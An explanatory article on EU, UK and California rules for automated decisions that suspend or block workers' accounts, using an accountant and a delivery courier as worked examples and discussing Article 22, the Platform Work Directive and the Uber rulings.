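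California's privacy regulator has rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, including decisions to suspend or dismiss employees and contractors. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must give notice before using the technology, explain its use on request, and let people opt out. They don't have to offer the opt-out if they let people appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

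| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | In force, with amendments under discussion |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act oversight duties for employment systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| UK rules on automated decisions | In force since February 2026 |
| California rules on automated decisions | Businesses already using the technology must comply by 1 January 2027 |

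### An accountant and a courier

Suppose an accountant in Germany can't sign in on Monday morning because the software has rated the account "high risk" and the employer's policy blocks accounts with that rating. The help desk restores access on Tuesday. The accountant gets paid as usual, and nothing goes on their record.

No human took part, so two of the three conditions in Article 22 are met. The third, that the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, is doubtful. In their guidelines on automated decisions, EU regulators look at whether a decision has a prolonged or permanent impact or seriously affects someone's circumstances. Losing a day's work at full pay probably does neither. The effect is much more likely to be significant if the employer stops the accountant's pay or uses the risk score as evidence of misconduct.

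The employer would then need an exception. Consent is a weak basis, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. Necessity for the employment contract is a better argument, but the employer would have to explain why a passkey check or a block on downloads wouldn't have been enough. A law can also authorise automated decisions, and the GDPR's introductory text mentions fraud prevention and the security of a service as possible purposes. But the employer would have to point to such a law, and a general duty to keep data safe may not be specific enough.

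Suppose a delivery platform's software suspends a courier at 6 p.m. on a Friday because someone signed in to the account from a new phone and changed the bank details. Nobody looks at the case until Monday, so the courier earns nothing all weekend. That effect is significant under almost any reading of Article 22.

Once the Platform Work Directive is in national law, the suspension breaks the rules from the first minute because no human decided on it. Reviewing the case on Monday doesn't change that. The platform would also have to send written reasons on the Friday. It can't convincingly argue that a manager "decided" when setting the threshold, because the directive refers to any decision about a person's account.

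The platform could comply by keeping someone on duty. If it has 50 such cases a day, handling them at six minutes each would take five hours, but the platform would still need cover through the night. This is affordable for a large platform but a burden for a small one.

### How short a hold can be

For an ordinary employee in the EU, holding an account for half an hour until an analyst can look at it is probably lawful if the employee stays on full pay, because it is hard to call the effect significant. Cancelling a session is safer still if the employee can sign back in straight away. In either case, the employer needs a lawful basis for processing the data, and keeping accounts secure will usually provide one.

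The answer is unsettled for platform workers, even under the GDPR alone. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on several claims by drivers against Uber and its rival Ola (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The court considered that a temporary block on a driver's account had no lasting effect and so wasn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

The Dutch data protection authority has since taken a stricter line. *Automated decisions*, from the French regulator CNIL, describes a case in which the Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million. The authority treated even temporary deactivations for suspected fraud as automated decisions, because no human was involved. A platform that relies on the 2021 ruling is therefore taking a large risk. The two positions may be compatible if the length of the block matters, but neither gives a safe number of minutes.

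The Platform Work Directive makes short holds harder to defend because its articles contain no exception for emergencies or brief restrictions. On a strict reading, a person must approve even a ten-minute hold. A platform could argue that the detriment has to be serious, as the rule's reference to restrictions and "any other decision of equivalent detriment" suggests. This argument is reasonable, but courts have had little chance to consider it because the deadline for national laws passed only days ago.

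Until courts settle the question, the safest automatic response is one that lets the worker keep earning. For example, the platform can ask for a passkey when a courier logs in from a new phone, and the real courier can carry on within seconds. Face checks need care because the directive forbids platforms to identify workers by searching a database of faces, though comparing a courier with their own stored photo is probably still allowed.

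It could also delay the change of bank details and keep paying into the old account. A thief would gain little, and the courier could work through the weekend. Someone could still argue that the delay restricts the account, but the courier would lose almost nothing, and a person could review the change on Monday.
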